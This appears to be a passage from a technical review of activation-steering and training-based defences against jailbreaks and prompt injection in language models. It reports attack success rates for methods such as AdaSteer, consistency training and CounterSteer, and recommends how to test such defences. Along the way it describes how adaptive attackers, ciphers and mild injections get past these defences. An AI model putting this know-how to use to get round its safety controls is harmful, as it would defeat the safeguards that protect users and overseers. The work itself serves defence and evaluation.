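| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 44.6 | 41.4 | 30.3 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 76.6 | 69.6 | 41.6 |
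| CAST | 63.4 | 42.0 | 34.1 |
| AdaSteer | 91.9 | 91.7 | 85.9 |

None of the three models resisted any cipher attacks with CAST, but they resisted 75% to 88% of them with AdaSteer. Zhao and colleagues explain that CAST's gate learned to separate plain harmful requests from harmless ones, whereas jailbreaks imitate harmless requests. A controller can therefore fail because its gate relies on the wrong feature, even when the activations contain a more useful one.

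With AdaSteer, the models answered 91% to 98% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 86% to 95% without steering, so these scores did not come from refusing everything. Removing the push towards compliance lowered the share of these requests they answered to 74% in Llama and 80% in Qwen, but hardly changed their resistance to attacks.

Zhao and colleagues tuned AdaSteer's coefficients on four jailbreak prompts, none of which were among the seven test attacks. The results are therefore good evidence that reading activations can help against unfamiliar attacks. However, Zhao and colleagues report no attack designed to defeat AdaSteer. An attacker who knew the design could try to influence both coefficients, one of which makes the model more compliant. In Qwen, jailbreaks and harmless prompts were already in similar positions along the second direction.

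### Training for consistent activations

Another response is to weaken the second premise by making activations depend less on how an attacker words a request. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced activation consistency training for this purpose. It changes the model's weights, using pairs that contain a plain request and a disguised version of the same request:

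loss = average of ‖h(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖²

Here h₀ is the original model's activation. The average covers every layer, but only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. If the training succeeds, the model treats a disguised request like the plain one. The training therefore helps only where the model already handles the plain request well.

As a test before training, Irpan and colleagues copied activations from a plain question into a version where the user suggested a wrong answer. Gemma 2 2B then avoided endorsing the wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying at a single layer raised the rate to only 65%, so the misleading text also affected the answer through other layers.

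"Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks" compares two ways of training a model to treat a disguised request like the plain one. Output consistency training teaches the model to give the disguised request the same answer it gives the plain one, while activation consistency training teaches it to process both with similar internal activations. In tests on Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two methods reduced sycophancy equally well, but training on outputs worked better against jailbreaks.

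In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) found a different ranking on five models that reason before they answer. They trained a separate attacker model against each defended model and allowed it 40 attempts per harmful request. The attackers succeeded on 88% to 100% of requests against undefended models, 1% to 57% after output training and 0% to 33% after activation training.

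They also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes, such as an email. Each attacker had eight attempts per task. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, after activation training. "Adapted" means the researchers trained the attacker against that particular defended model.

| Model | Jailbreaks, known | Jailbreaks, adapted | Injections, known | Injections, adapted |
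|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.4 | 14 | 0.2 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 59.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0 | 0 | 34.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.5 | 1 | 39.3 | 37.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 11.2 | 33 | 2.0 | 96.3 |

Known injections almost never worked on Gemma, while the adapted attacker succeeded on nearly every task. The extra attempts explain only a small part of this difference. If each attempt succeeded independently 2% of the time, at least one of eight would succeed on about 15% of tasks.

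Researchers who test only against known attacks can also rank two defences in the wrong order. In GPT-OSS-20B, known injections succeeded 27.6% of the time after output training and 39.3% after activation training, but adapted attackers succeeded on 57.4% of tasks after output training and 37.0% after activation training.

Activation training lowered MMLU accuracy by about 3 to 8 points in the models trained against jailbreaks. Shah and colleagues did not test attackers with direct access to the model's gradients, who could be stronger.

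This training changes the model in a way that resembles adding a steering vector. In Qwen3-8B, Shah and colleagues averaged the difference between the trained and original models' activations. Adding the resulting vector to the original model at high strength made it refuse almost all jailbreaks, but also about 21% of harmless prompts. At half that strength, the model refused almost no harmless prompts but resisted far fewer jailbreaks.

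An engineer could apply the same principle to a controller by training its gate to give the same coefficient for plain and disguised versions of a request. Neither study tested this.

### Attackers who know the defence

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) defends agents (models that can use tools such as email and web search) against prompt injection without using a gate. It subtracts a fixed direction from the activations of every token that a tool returns, whether or not the text looks suspicious, so an attacker has no detection step to evade.

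Russinovich assumed that attackers might know the full design. An attacker that used the model's gradients and was given the exact vector and its strength succeeded in 2 of 52 cases. Another attacker rewrote its injections in response to the defended agent's behaviour. It succeeded in 17.5% of cases on one model and 18.8% on another, compared with 67.3% and 73.0% without the defence.

But a different kind of attack, meant to alter a detail of an action the user had requested, succeeded on 13 of 18 tasks with the defence and on all 18 without it. The most effective wordings were mild, while the steering direction came from injections that claimed authority. So even without a gate, fixed steering can be too weak against attacks unlike those used to derive its direction.

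Russinovich also tested AGRI, in which a probe decides when to add text to the start of the model's reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, the adaptive attacker had a success rate of 14.3% against AGRI and 17.5% against the fixed vector, but AGRI kept only 78% of the model's performance on ordinary tasks, compared with about 91% for the fixed vector. In Qwen3-30B, AGRI was less secure but did not reduce performance on ordinary tasks. The comparison is not conclusive, because Russinovich had to rebuild AGRI from its published description, but it shows that a gated defence can compete with an always-on one under attack.

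### What a sound test includes

Tests of a controller should cover related behaviours as well as the one it targets. If a controller reduces needless refusals, the tests should check that the model still refuses harmful requests, both plain and disguised. Even a controller for JSON output or tone needs safety tests. If a controller makes a model rely more on supplied text, the tests should include irrelevant and misleading passages.

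The test should include some attacks unlike any that the engineer used to train the controller or set its thresholds. Holding out individual prompts is not enough if the training data still contains other attacks of the same kind. For example, if the training data contains role-play attacks, the test could use ciphers or other languages.

The test also needs attackers who know about the controller and can adapt their attacks while it is running. Some should see only the model's answers, as most real users do. Others should know how the controller works, including its weights if the engineer plans to publish them. The unsteered, always-steered and gated versions of the model should each face attackers who have adapted to that version, with the same number of attempts. Reusing attacks developed against the unsteered model could make the controller look safer than it is.

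Because attackers can try again, a test should count the tasks they eventually break as well as the attempts that succeed. In one of Russinovich's tests, only 0.7% of attempts succeeded, but they broke 3 of 18 tasks. Some uncertainty remains even when no attempt succeeds. Shah and colleagues recorded a 0% success rate for adapted jailbreaks, with a 95% confidence interval that reached 4%.

For each successful attack, the engineer should record the controller's coefficient. A coefficient near zero suggests that a refusal controller failed to recognise the attack, so the gate needs improving. If the coefficient was high, the steering was too weak or in the wrong direction. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever the vector, layers or strength change. Engineers should also repeat them when the gate or threshold changes.
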